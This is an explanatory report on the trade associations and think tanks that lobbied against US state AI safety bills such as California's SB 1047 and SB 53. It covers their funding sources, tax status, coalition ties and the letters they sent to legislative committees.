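# Think tanks and trade groups that organized opposition to state AI safety bills

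## The state bills and the organizations that opposed them

In 2025 and 2026, American state legislators introduced well over two thousand bills on artificial intelligence (AI). Some would place safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Others cover companies that use AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Since 2024, a loose set of trade associations and free-market think tanks has worked to stop or narrow such bills, or to have Congress override them. The most active include NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association, the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute. They mainly argue that differing state laws form a "patchwork" that a company working nationwide cannot reasonably follow. The bills' sponsors mostly reply that Congress has not acted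 and that they will not wait for it.

### Why the states were writing AI law

Congress has passed no general AI safety law, and states have introduced many AI bills of their own. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *What's Next for State AI Regulation*, a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, counted 45 states with AI bills in 2024 and more than a thousand bills by August 2025. Most such bills fail. Clark (2025), in *Tech Industry's Battle against AI Regulation in CA & More*, put the number enacted by that August at only about 120. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order seems to have deterred few legislators. Six months later the Associated Press, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), reported that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in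 the year before, and that Republicans had written some of them.

A large state's law also has effects well beyond its borders, because developers generally sell the same model everywhere. California, New York and Illinois hold about 20% of the US population but, by their lawmakers' estimate, roughly 40% of the country's AI market. Carson (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described the result as a de facto national standard. The industry had recognized the importance of state legislatures before AI became the issue. In 19 states that require full disclosure, technology companies and their trade groups spent at least $4.4 million on lobbying in 2013 and $13.4 million in 2023, according to figures that the research group OpenSecrets compiled for the state politics outlet Pluribus News.

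Some of the officials behind the state laws would rather have a federal one. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said so when he signed his state's AI safety law in July 2026, and he was still calling for a federal framework that November, as CBS News reported in *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Both sides therefore say publicly that Congress should legislate, but they disagree about what a federal law should require and whether it should preempt, or displace, existing state laws. A federal moratorium would ban the enforcement of state AI laws for a set number of years. Preemption and a moratorium can overlap. A draft bill of June 2026, for example, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

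### Frontier-model bills and high-risk AI bills

A frontier-model bill places safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 1047 was the first to draw national attention, and much of the later argument refers to its text. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Probably no model on the market had crossed that threshold when the bill passed. A lower threshold applied to companies that heavily modified such a model. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical harm".

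The bill defined critical harm narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it, along with other harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and, from 2026, required them to hire an outside auditor every year.

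The frontier bills that followed rely much more on disclosure. SB 1047 required a developer to be able to shut a model down in an emergency. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the draft of SB 53, California's 2025 bill, then before the committee instead required a developer to disclose whether it had that ability. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act moved the same way. It began with SB 1047's thresholds for computing power and cost, but the final version matches SB 53 on which developers it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

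Illinois then adopted the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and added a yearly audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The audit is a smaller step from SB 1047, which had included a yearly audit two years earlier.

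High-risk AI bills regulate AI used in decisions about jobs, credit, housing or health care, mainly to prevent discrimination. They divide duties between the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it on customers or workers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) is the model for these bills. It applies to "consequential decisions" in eight areas: education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Virginia's HB 2094 copied the approach with a narrower scope, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia's High-Risk AI Developer and Deployer Act Awaits Governor's Signature* (2025). It would have required risk management and impact assessments, according to a summary in the legislation database AGORA, *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)*.

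Connecticut's SB 5 does not fit neatly into either family. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes a 39-section law that covers companion chatbots, hiring software, social media and labels for AI-generated content. Employers must tell applicants and workers when software helps make employment decisions about them, but they do not have to audit it for bias. The law also borrows terms from the frontier bills ("large frontier developer", "catastrophic risk"), but uses them only to protect employees who report dangers.

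| Bill | Year | Family | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Frontier-model | Write and follow a safety protocol, keep a shutdown capability, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | 2024 | High-risk AI | Developers and deployers take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination |
| Virginia HB 2094 | 2025 | High-risk AI | Manage risks, assess impacts and disclose risks of discrimination |
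| California SB 53 | 2025 | Frontier-model | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Frontier-model | Keep a safety plan against widespread harm and report serious incidents |
| Connecticut SB 5 | 2026 | Mixed | Give notice of AI in employment decisions, add safeguards to companion chatbots, protect frontier-AI whistleblowers |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Frontier-model | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours, and pay for a yearly independent audit |

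Frontier-model bills directly bind a handful of developers, while high-risk bills can apply to any bank, hospital, landlord or employer that screens people with software. That broader reach helps explain why general business lobbies care about AI bills.

### What each kind of organization may do

Nearly all of the opponents are nonprofits, but US tax law gives different kinds of nonprofit very different freedom to lobby.

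A trade association represents an industry and gets most of its money from its member companies. It is usually organized under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which lets it lobby without limit for its members' common business interests. Members can deduct their dues as a business expense, except the share that pays for lobbying.

A think tank publishes policy research and advocacy and is usually a charity under section 501(c)(3). Its donors can deduct their gifts, but it must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. A charity that wants a fixed lobbying limit can choose a spending test, which allows 20% of the first $500,000 of its yearly spending and a falling share of the rest, up to $1 million in total. Under that test, a study that takes a side on a bill does not count as lobbying if it sets out the facts fully and fairly and does not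 directly urge readers to act on the bill. Testimony that a legislative committee has requested in writing does not count either.

The third type is the 501(c)(4) advocacy group, known in the tax code as a social welfare organization. It can lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Some charities have a sister 501(c)(4) for work they cannot do themselves. The American Legislative Exchange Council, for example, has ALEC Action.

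### The technology trade associations

Steve DelBianco helped start NetChoice in 2001 as a coalition of e-commerce businesses and is its president. NetChoice's *About Us* gives its mission as making the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression". It is the group most ready to sue. The timeline on the same page includes cases against ten states over issues such as sales taxes, rules on minors and content moderation.

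Chamber of Progress works on the Democratic side. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, worked for Democrats in Congress before leading Google's policy and external affairs team, Axios reported in *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021). The group's stated aim is a "progressive society, economy, workforce, and consumer climate". Its corporate backers have no board seats and no vote on its work, Kovacevich told MediaPost for *Google Veteran Launches Tech Policy Organization*.

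CCIA, whose president is Matthew Schruers, dates from 1972 and became known for supporting antitrust cases against dominant firms such as IBM and Microsoft. It presents itself as a champion of "open markets, open systems, and open networks" on its page about AI bills, *State Legislation*.

TechNet, a bipartisan network of senior technology executives, started in 1997. It represents nearly 90 companies, including startups and makers of self-driving cars, and lobbies in all 50 states. It became more important after the Internet Association, once the industry's leading advocate, closed in 2021.

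The Consumer Technology Association was stepping up its lobbying against California's AI bills in August 2025, alongside BSA and Chamber of Progress, as Clark noted. The association began as a group of radio manufacturers in the 1920s and runs CES, the electronics fair in Las Vegas. Gary Shapiro, who became its head in 1991, has long argued for light regulation.

BSA, founded in 1988 as the Business Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software to other businesses. Victoria Espinel, a former White House official for intellectual property, took over in 2013. BSA often negotiates the wording of bills that other groups simply oppose. BSA (2024) proposed edits to Colorado's act that would narrow its coverage by defining "consequential decision" as a decision "made by a deployer" that affects a consumer's eligibility for a service.

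The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) formed in 1999 through the merger of a software publishers' group and an association of information companies. Its members include publishers and data businesses as well as software firms, so it follows copyright and privacy bills as closely as AI bills. Chris Mohr, a copyright lawyer, was its president during the fights over state AI bills in 2024 and 2025.

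### The general business lobbies

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), founded in 1890, represents employers of every kind in the state where the largest AI developers are based. Jennifer Barrera became its chief executive in 2021. For years the chamber has published a list of bills it calls "job killers", and state legislators try to keep their bills off it.

Its national counterpart, the US Chamber of Commerce, was founded in 1912 and has been led by Suzanne Clark since 2021. The Chamber's technology arm, led by Jordan Crenshaw, promotes a federal "learning period" on AI that would free companies from state rules (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Chamber Technology Engagement Center*). In October 2026 the Chamber also submitted testimony on ten AI bills before the New York City Council. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz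 (2026) warned of a regulatory patchwork and asked whether the city needed its own rules, since the state had already enacted the RAISE Act.

### The think tanks and ALEC

Eli Lehrer and several colleagues founded the R Street Institute in Washington in 2012, after breaking with the Heartland Institute over its climate campaigning. R Street favors free markets and limited, effective government, and is more willing than many groups on the right to work with Democrats. Adam Thierer, its best-known writer on AI, was an early advocate of the federal moratorium, which he called a "learning period".

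The Abundance Institute, founded in 2024, is openly enthusiastic about technology. Its founder and chief executive, Christopher Koopman, said "Pessimism is a choice" in the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*. Koopman earlier helped launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. Neil Chilson, who heads the institute's AI policy work, came from the same center and was once chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *About Neil*, a biography on Congress's website.

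TechFreedom is a small, broadly libertarian think tank in Washington that the lawyer Berin Szóka founded in 2010. It specializes in legal arguments, especially about free speech and the limits of regulators' powers.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), founded in 1973, brings together state legislators, most of them conservative Republicans, with companies and advocacy groups to agree on model bills that the legislators can introduce in their own states. It has direct ties to the trade associations through DelBianco, who sits on its Private Enterprise Board, according to his NetChoice profile, *Steve DelBianco*.

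### How the groups divide the work

Pluribus News' *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses* counts at least a dozen technology trade groups working in state capitals. Many have the same companies as members. Schruers, of CCIA, said there was more than enough work for several organizations and described "a bit of zone defense going on", a sports term for guarding an area instead of a particular opponent.

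The groups differ in their politics. NetChoice makes a libertarian case. Kovacevich, who calls himself a "pro-tech Democrat", told Pluribus News that his group also spends much of its time fighting bills, but with arguments that progressives are more likely to accept, such as that a tax on deliveries falls hardest on the poor or that a social media law could harm marginalized groups. The groups also use different methods. NetChoice goes to court, TechNet keeps lobbyists across the country, and BSA proposes changes to the definitions in bills.

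Critics think the groups differ mostly in branding. Katie Paul directs the Tech Transparency Project, which tracks the money that large technology companies give to advocacy groups. Paul told Pluribus News that the branding may be designed for Republicans or for Democrats but that "ultimately they are rowing in the same direction", against any form of tech regulation. In the same article, David Edmonson, TechNet's head of state policy, said the industry benefits when the groups are "kind of rowing in the same direction", but added that each has its own priorities.

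Paul seems right about the direction but too sweeping about "any form". After California passed its privacy law in 2018, industry lobbyists helped write an alternative, and more than a dozen states adopted versions of it. The industry therefore supported some regulation, though of a kind it could shape. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress both say that member companies have no vote on their positions, but this is weak evidence either way, since a company that dislikes a group's positions can stop paying dues.

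Legislators often argue with an association without ever meeting the companies behind it. Maggie O'Neil, a Maine representative whose strict privacy bill failed against a broad business coalition, told Pluribus News that lawmakers "very rarely" heard directly from companies such as Facebook, Google or Amazon. The associations do not speak for every AI company, however. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, supported the Illinois audit bill and sent representatives to the signing, while TechNet objected to the audit requirement.

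## Who pays these organizations, and what the money shows

The companies that an AI bill would regulate often leave the public argument to trade associations and think tanks, and help pay for it through dues, donations and renting space at a trade show that one of the associations owns. Foundations cover a large part of some think tanks' costs, and some nonprofits pass money on to others. Some of these payments are much easier for outsiders to trace than others, mainly because only some donors have to report their gifts.

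Most of the evidence comes from Form 990, the public tax return that all but the smallest US nonprofits file each year. It lists total revenue, a rough breakdown by type of income, the pay of senior staff and the larger grants that the organization made. The public copy normally leaves out donors' names, and since 2020 trade associations and 501(c)(4) groups have not had to give those names even to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Researchers therefore have to look for donations in the donors' own filings. Foundations and trade associations must list their grants on their returns, but ordinary companies don't have to. As a result, a $2 million corporate gift to a think tank may not appear in any public record, even though a $20,000 foundation grant usually would. Tallies based on these returns therefore understate corporate money by an amount that outsiders cannot determine.

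### Membership dues: NetChoice and Chamber of Progress

NetChoice's revenue grew from $1.7 million in 2017 to $3.2 million in 2020, $14.6 million in 2021 and $34.1 million in 2022, then fell to $15.3 million in 2023, according to ProPublica's *Netchoice*, a page in its archive of nonprofit tax returns. Impala's *NetChoice*, a profile on a website for fundraisers, gives $22.6 million for 2024 and adds that no single funder supplied half or more of it. Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, lists Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and X among the members in *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*. The tax returns do not show what each member pays. CCIA also gave NetChoice about $519,000 in 2022, so a company that belongs to both associations may have funded NetChoice directly and through CCIA.

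Chamber of Progress had the same spike in revenue. ProPublica's *Chamber Of Progress* shows $10.6 million in 2021, $29.9 million in 2022, $8.7 million in 2023 and $9.7 million in 2024. The returns don't list any companies, but the group's corporate partners at its launch in 2021 included Amazon, Facebook, Google and Uber. The group reports almost all of its income as "program services", while NetChoice reports almost all of its own as "contributions". The difference probably means little, since an association can book dues under either heading, depending on what members get in return.

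In 2022 Congress was considering an antitrust bill aimed at the largest online platforms, and the industry campaigned hard against it. Much of the money probably went to that campaign. NetChoice spent $31.6 million that year, only about $2 million of it on salaries. State AI safety bills cannot explain the spike in spending, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022 and SB 1047 was introduced more than a year later. But the spike suggests that the members of both groups can multiply the groups' budgets within a year or two when a bill worries them enough, and can cut them again afterward.

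### A trade show that helps pay for lobbying

The Consumer Technology Association is far richer than the others. Siviq's *Consumer Technology Association*, which reproduces data from the association's 2024 tax return, shows revenue of $153.8 million. Program services, which include membership dues and the CES fair, brought in $123.8 million, and investments brought in $28.9 million. The association received no contributions. Its five highest-paid contractors all worked on the fair. The highest paid was the Venetian resort in Las Vegas, which received $9.2 million for exhibit space.

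The pandemic shows roughly how much program revenue comes from CES. The fair took place only online in January 2021, and program revenue fell from $127.4 million in 2020 to $18.3 million in 2021, according to ProPublica's *Consumer Technology Association*. Dues were therefore probably under $18.3 million that year. Some members may have paid less than usual during the pandemic, so dues could exceed that in other years, but CES clearly provides most of the program revenue in a normal year.

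The association reinvests its profits from CES in services to the industry, according to the World Economic Forum's *Consumer Technology Association (CTA)*. The same profile lists policy advocacy among the services for members and puts membership at more than 2,200 companies, 80% of them small businesses and startups. CES exhibitors therefore help support the association's lobbying on AI bills, even if they have no view on the bills. The CES income also makes the association less dependent on dues from a few large technology companies than NetChoice probably is. The association reported about $5 million in lobbying and political costs on all subjects for 2024, roughly 4.5% of its spending.

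### R Street's donors

R Street had revenue of $15.1 million in 2024, up from $11.0 million the year before, and donations made up 99% of it, according to ProPublica's *R Street Institute*. Grantable's *R Street Institute*, a profile compiled from donors' tax returns, lists 58 funders that gave $28.3 million between 2018 and 2025. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave by far the most, $7.1 million. The Knight Foundation gave $2.1 million, the Energy Foundation $1.9 million and the Charles Koch Institute $935,000. Many of the grants are for work on clean energy, elections or criminal justice. Knight's $800,000 grant in 2024 was for technology policy research on the quality of online information.

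Very little of R Street's traced money comes from the technology industry. The Consumer Technology Association gave $18,743 in 2024. However, the traced grants cover only about a third of the roughly $83 million in donations R Street received from 2018 through 2024. The records for 2018 and 2019 look incomplete, but even if all the traced money had arrived from 2020 onward, it would make up only 44% of donations in those years. The rest came from individuals, companies and other donors not named in the profile.

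Some of R Street's money probably came from large technology companies. In 2021, the American Principles Project, a conservative group that wants stricter rules for such companies, launched a tracker based on public disclosures that listed R Street among the recipients of their money. According to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group challenges Big Tech by highlighting shadow lobbying efforts*, the tracker covered organizations that had received at least $10,000, and the average was about $250,000. That average covers hundreds of organizations, so it gives little indication of how much R Street received. LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people and organizations, also links Google to R Street.

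People on the right have suspected R Street of depending on left-leaning funders instead. InfluenceWatch, a project of the conservative Capital Research Center, calculated that left-leaning foundations supplied 26% of the contributions R Street received between 2012 and 2017. R Street has said it accepts no government funding, to stay independent, according to a copy of its statement in LittleSis' *R Street and Heartland Institute have/had a generic relationship*.

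### The Abundance Institute and the Koch network

The Abundance Institute reported revenue of about $7.1 million in its 2024 filing, the only one that Siviq lists. That is a lot for a new think tank. R Street, by comparison, raised less than $1 million in 2012 and did not pass $7 million until 2017. One or more wealthy backers probably supported the institute from the start, but the available records do not identify them.

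Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (June 2025) called the institute "tech-backed" and quoted Neil Chilson, its head of AI policy, on the proposed federal moratorium. The article named no company, donor or sum, so readers cannot use it to check the description, though it may well be right given the institute's subject and early income. Christopher Koopman, the founder, told the University of Utah that the institute speaks for businesses and innovators "that don't exist yet", which describes its purpose but does not identify its funders.

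The Abundance Institute's links to Charles Koch, the oil and gas billionaire who has financed libertarian causes for decades, are mainly through Koopman's and Chilson's past jobs. Chilson was a senior research fellow at Stand Together, a network of nonprofits Koch founded, and at the Charles Koch Institute (now Stand Together Trust), according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson*. Koopman and Chilson's former employer, the Center for Growth and Opportunity, opened with financial help from the Charles Koch Foundation. LittleSis' *Neil Chilson* calls the Abundance Institute "Koch-backed". The jobs help explain why the institute's views resemble Koch's, but they do not establish that his network funded it.

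The Stand Together Chamber of Commerce gave R Street $100,000 in 2024 and TechFreedom $40,000 in 2023, according to Kindora's *Stand Together Chamber of Commerce*. R Street also received $935,000 from the Charles Koch Institute. Consumer Watchdog's *Koch Network* (2026) traces Koch-linked money to 15 of the 22 groups it profiles, including the Frontier Institute in Montana and the Pelican Institute in Louisiana. It defines Koch-linked money broadly, counting money that came through DonorsTrust, a fund that many conservative donors use.

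Koch's companies also have a commercial interest in AI. DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* (2025) reported that Koch, Inc. has started building data centers and that more data centers could increase demand for natural gas. In March 2025 Americans for Prosperity, the network's main political group, complained to the federal government about more than 800 state AI proposals that it called "couched in fear of the technology". But most of the material DeSmog reviewed concerns energy and building permits, so it is better evidence of the network's interest in data centers than of its motives for opposing AI safety bills.

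| Organization | Revenue, 2024 | Technology companies publicly linked to it | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | $22.6 million | Alphabet, Meta and X, as members | What each member pays |
| Chamber of Progress | $9.7 million | Amazon, Facebook, Google and Uber, as partners at its launch | What each partner pays |
| Consumer Technology Association | $153.8 million | More than 2,200 members of all sizes | What each company pays in dues and at CES |
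| R Street Institute | $15.1 million | Google, with no amount given | The source of more than half of its donations |
| Abundance Institute | $7.1 million | None by name | All of its donors |

### Grants from one nonprofit to another

NetChoice also gave about $2.4 million in grants to 30 organizations, according to the latest filing in Kindora's *Netchoice*. Kindora dates the grants 2025, but they match what Issue One reports for 2024. TechFreedom received $365,000, a quarter of the $1.46 million in revenue that ProPublica's *Techfreedom* shows for 2024. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, received $125,000, and ALEC received $30,000. Nine think tanks that each work mainly in one state received $300,000 in total, including the James Madison Institute in Florida, the Libertas Institute in Utah and the Frontier Institute. Kindora lists the purpose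 of all these grants as general support, so none was formally for work on AI.

NetChoice's largest grant of 2024 went to Patriot Voices, a 501(c)(4) group that former Republican senator Rick Santorum and his wife founded in 2012. Issue One found that the grant was $580,000, more than 75% of the roughly $740,000 that Patriot Voices raised that year. The group was campaigning against the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill on children's use of social media that the Senate had passed 91 to 3. Because the grant concerned children's online safety, it is not evidence that NetChoice paid anyone to oppose a state AI bill.

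It does show how a trade association can provide most of the funding for a group whose name doesn't suggest a link to the technology industry. Issue One found a similar case a year earlier, when NetChoice supplied all of the $210,000 that the Stop Child Predators Coalition raised in 2023. Issue One was campaigning for stricter rules on social media, but its figures come from tax returns, and Kindora lists both grants.

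The Consumer Technology Association's grants look less like an attempt to buy allies. More than half of the $1.8 million it gave in 2024 went to its own charitable foundation. It gave $12,000 to ALEC and $15,000 to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, but also $25,000 to the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that has often supported rules the industry dislikes.

### What the companies disclose themselves

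A few large companies publish lists of the outside groups they support. In August 2021 the Tech Transparency Project combined the lists from Google, Facebook and Amazon into a searchable database. At its launch, it covered disclosures since 2015 and included at least 771 organizations, according to the project's *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding*. Fifty-eight of them had received money from all three companies.

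Companies publish these lists voluntarily, so they can leave a group out or stop publishing. The lists show which groups a company funded but not how much it gave, so a $5,000 conference sponsorship counts the same as a grant that pays for a whole department. They can also be wrong. The Future of Music Coalition said Google kept listing it after the funding stopped in 2016. The project planned to add data from tax returns and news reports, and a later version also covers Apple.

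The groups in the database also vary in their politics. The 58 that received money from all three companies include the Mercatus Center, which consistently argues for less regulation, and the American Antitrust Institute, which favors tougher enforcement against dominant firms. A listing is a reason to ask a group how much it received and for what, but it can't predict the group's position. The project has also had funders with a stake in the subject. Oracle, then in a long legal fight with Google, acknowledged in 2016 that it had given money to the campaign the project grew out of.

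### From funding to position

These groups' views often predate the AI bills, which weakens the explanation critics often give, that a group's beliefs come from its donors. NetChoice was fighting internet taxes and regulation two decades before the first frontier-model bill. Adam Thierer published *Permissionless Innovation*, a book-length case against precautionary rules for new technology, in 2014, long before he joined R Street. Donors look for people who already agree with them, so their gifts would match the recipients' opinions even if the money had never changed anyone's mind.

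R Street also fits the theory badly. Its known funders would lead one to expect work on clean energy and prisons, but not a campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws. The missing donations could change that conclusion.

The groups' defenses are not very strong, though. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress say that members have no vote on positions, and Meta states on its website that it does "not always agree" with the organizations it supports, as Pluribus News reported. Both statements could be true even if a group avoids subjects that would annoy its largest funder. The best-known case involves the left-leaning think tank New America, which in 2017 parted with a team that had criticized Google. According to the Tech Transparency Project, the split reportedly followed a complaint from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and a major donor. New America denied that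 Google had caused it. Such cases are hard to find because writers who avoid a subject leave no record of doing so.

Money probably affects how much a group can do more than what it thinks. If NetChoice withdrew its support, TechFreedom would presumably hold the same opinions but publish fewer of them. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project made a version of this argument to the Washington Examiner. He did not regard groups like R Street as complete "shills", but he objected that the companies were "laundering talking points through conservative organizations that people really like".

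This matters most to a legislator when groups present themselves as a coalition. If NetChoice, TechFreedom, ALEC, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the nine state think tanks all opposed the same bill, thirteen organizations would appear to have reached the same conclusion independently, but one of them would have given money to the other twelve. Their arguments could still be correct, but the number of opponents would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

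### Whether the money changes outcomes

It is hard to show that the companies get anything for their dues. Lynette Spillman, a sociologist who wrote a book about American trade associations, told Pluribus News that "there is actually no knock-down evidence anywhere" that associations generally help their members' profits directly. She thinks large companies join many associations because membership is cheap for them and works as "a sort of insurance policy".

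Research on lobbying in general suggests modest effects. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington over four years and found almost no relationship between a side's resources and its success, partly because wealthy groups often lined up on both sides. Policy did not change on most of the issues, so whoever defends existing policy starts with a large advantage. Opponents of new AI bills have that advantage in state legislatures, but not in their campaign for federal preemption, where they need to get new legislation passed.

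Lobbying can be worth paying for even when its effect is small. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment only very slightly, yet brought an average return of more than 130%. Both can be true because the stakes are so large. If a law would cost an industry $1 billion, lowering its chance of passage by one percentage point is worth $10 million, more than Chamber of Progress took in during 2024.

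An experiment also found that donors get better access. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group asked congressional offices to meet with its members. When the group revealed that the attendees were campaign donors, senior officials took part three to four times as often. The study covered only Congress and measured who came to the meetings, not how anyone voted later. State legislators usually have fewer staff, so they may rely more on what lobbyists tell them, but the study did not test this.

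The industry's recent record in the states is mixed, roughly as this research would suggest. Pluribus News reports that technology groups generally failed to stop state laws on social media, but that NetChoice then persuaded courts to block many of them. In California, the industry helped weaken a bill on social media's harms to children so much that its sponsor withdrew it. Neither example separates the effect of money from that of good arguments, sympathetic legislators or the First Amendment.

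### Donors on the other side

Groups that promote state AI bills have wealthy donors too. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) examined two of them, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which were supporting safety bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Its head, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy gave an initial $3 million for a program that places policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

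Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same law firm to lobby in Nebraska and spent nearly $50,000 there between January and mid-March 2026. A Republican legislator introduced the bill they supported within days of their registration. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Representative Doug Fiefia shortly before he introduced a similar bill. It also commissioned a poll there and used the results in mass text messages to voters. Encode told the Washington Examiner that it is nonpartisan and works with both parties. The Secure AI Project said that the public in every state where it works overwhelmingly supports guardrails on AI.

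The same standards should apply to these groups as to their opponents. Beckstead's years at Open Philanthropy are about as informative as Chilson's time at Stand Together. Both job histories suggest shared ideas but don't settle the question of payment. Revanur started Encode in 2020 to campaign against a California ballot measure on algorithms in the courts, so Encode's interest in regulating AI also predates the recent wave of bills.

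The industry clearly spends more in total, although no available figures compare the two sides on AI bills alone. OpenSecrets counted $13.4 million in technology lobbying across 19 states in 2023, or about $700,000 per state. At their early pace in Nebraska, Encode and the Secure AI Project would together spend roughly $240,000 there in a year. But the industry figure covers privacy, taxes, social media and every other issue the companies lobby on, while the two safety groups were concentrating on AI. The safety groups may therefore sometimes match or outspend the industry on a single AI bill in a small state.

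The gap looks much wider nationally. The Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's Lobbying Web* (2026) counts $1.3 billion in federal lobbying since 2020 by seven large technology companies and the groups they belong to. That total includes the groups' lobbying on all subjects and excludes state lobbying, so it shows how much the industry can afford to spend on lobbying but not how much it has spent against AI safety bills. It also excludes the super PACs that both sides now use to influence elections.

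## Letters and testimony in the legislature: California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Trade associations spend much of their lobbying money on people who follow individual bills, write letters about them and testify at hearings. A California bill normally must pass a policy committee, an appropriations committee and a floor vote in each house before it reaches the governor. Before each hearing, committee staff publish an analysis that lists the organizations on each side and quotes some of their letters. A letter that arrives in time can therefore reach every member of the committee, sometimes with a written reply from the staff. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in February 2024, drew letters at every stage.

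### What SB 1047 first required

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 was much stricter than the one that eventually passed. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any other model likely to perform about as well, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model had a "hazardous capability" or came close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that made it significantly easier to cause disasters like those in the final bill's definition of critical harm. The developer also had to allow for what outside experts might get the model to do by training it further (fine-tuning).

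Developers that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury and were then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Those that could not make it had duties similar to those in the final bill, except that they had to be able to shut down every copy of the model.

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would collect the certifications and issue guidance. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A court could order the deletion of a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

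### The letters, stage by stage

Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 11 about SB 1047. It objected that the bill regulated developers when the real problem was misbehavior by users, and that nobody could know a model's capabilities before training it. It also predicted the bill would protect the largest companies from new competitors. It praised one part of the bill, CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

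On March 26, eight organizations sent a more detailed letter, which CalChamber lobbyist Ronak Daylami signed on their behalf. They were CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet, SIIA, the Association of National Advertisers, the Insights Association, and two California groups, one representing manufacturers and one advocating limits on lawsuits. They argued that the bill put developers in a "catch-22" because developers had to show that a model was safe before training it but could not test it without training it (CCIA, 2024).

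The committee's staff rejected this reading. They wrote that the bill required a developer to determine whether it could make the safety determination, and that a developer that could not could still train the model with safeguards in place. They expected that most developers would be unable to make the determination. The staff were more sympathetic to the complaint that terms such as "industry best practices" were vague, and Wiener promised to keep working on the wording.

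The staff seem to have been right about the text, and the coalition left the catch-22 out of its next letter, sent to the Senate Appropriations Committee on May 8. By then Wiener had replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption". The coalition, which had grown to ten organizations, called this "a distinction without a difference" because the definition was the same and developers without the exemption had the same duties as before. Much of the rest of the letter, in the copy from SIIA (2024), repeated the March letter word for word. The main addition, suited to a committee that handles the budget, was a warning that the bill would cost the state tens of millions of dollars and could drive away future tax revenue.

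In June, the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) published a separate letter from a coalition of free-market think tanks and their allies. The coalition argued that computing costs fall so quickly that a competitor could train a model six months later and escape regulation altogether.

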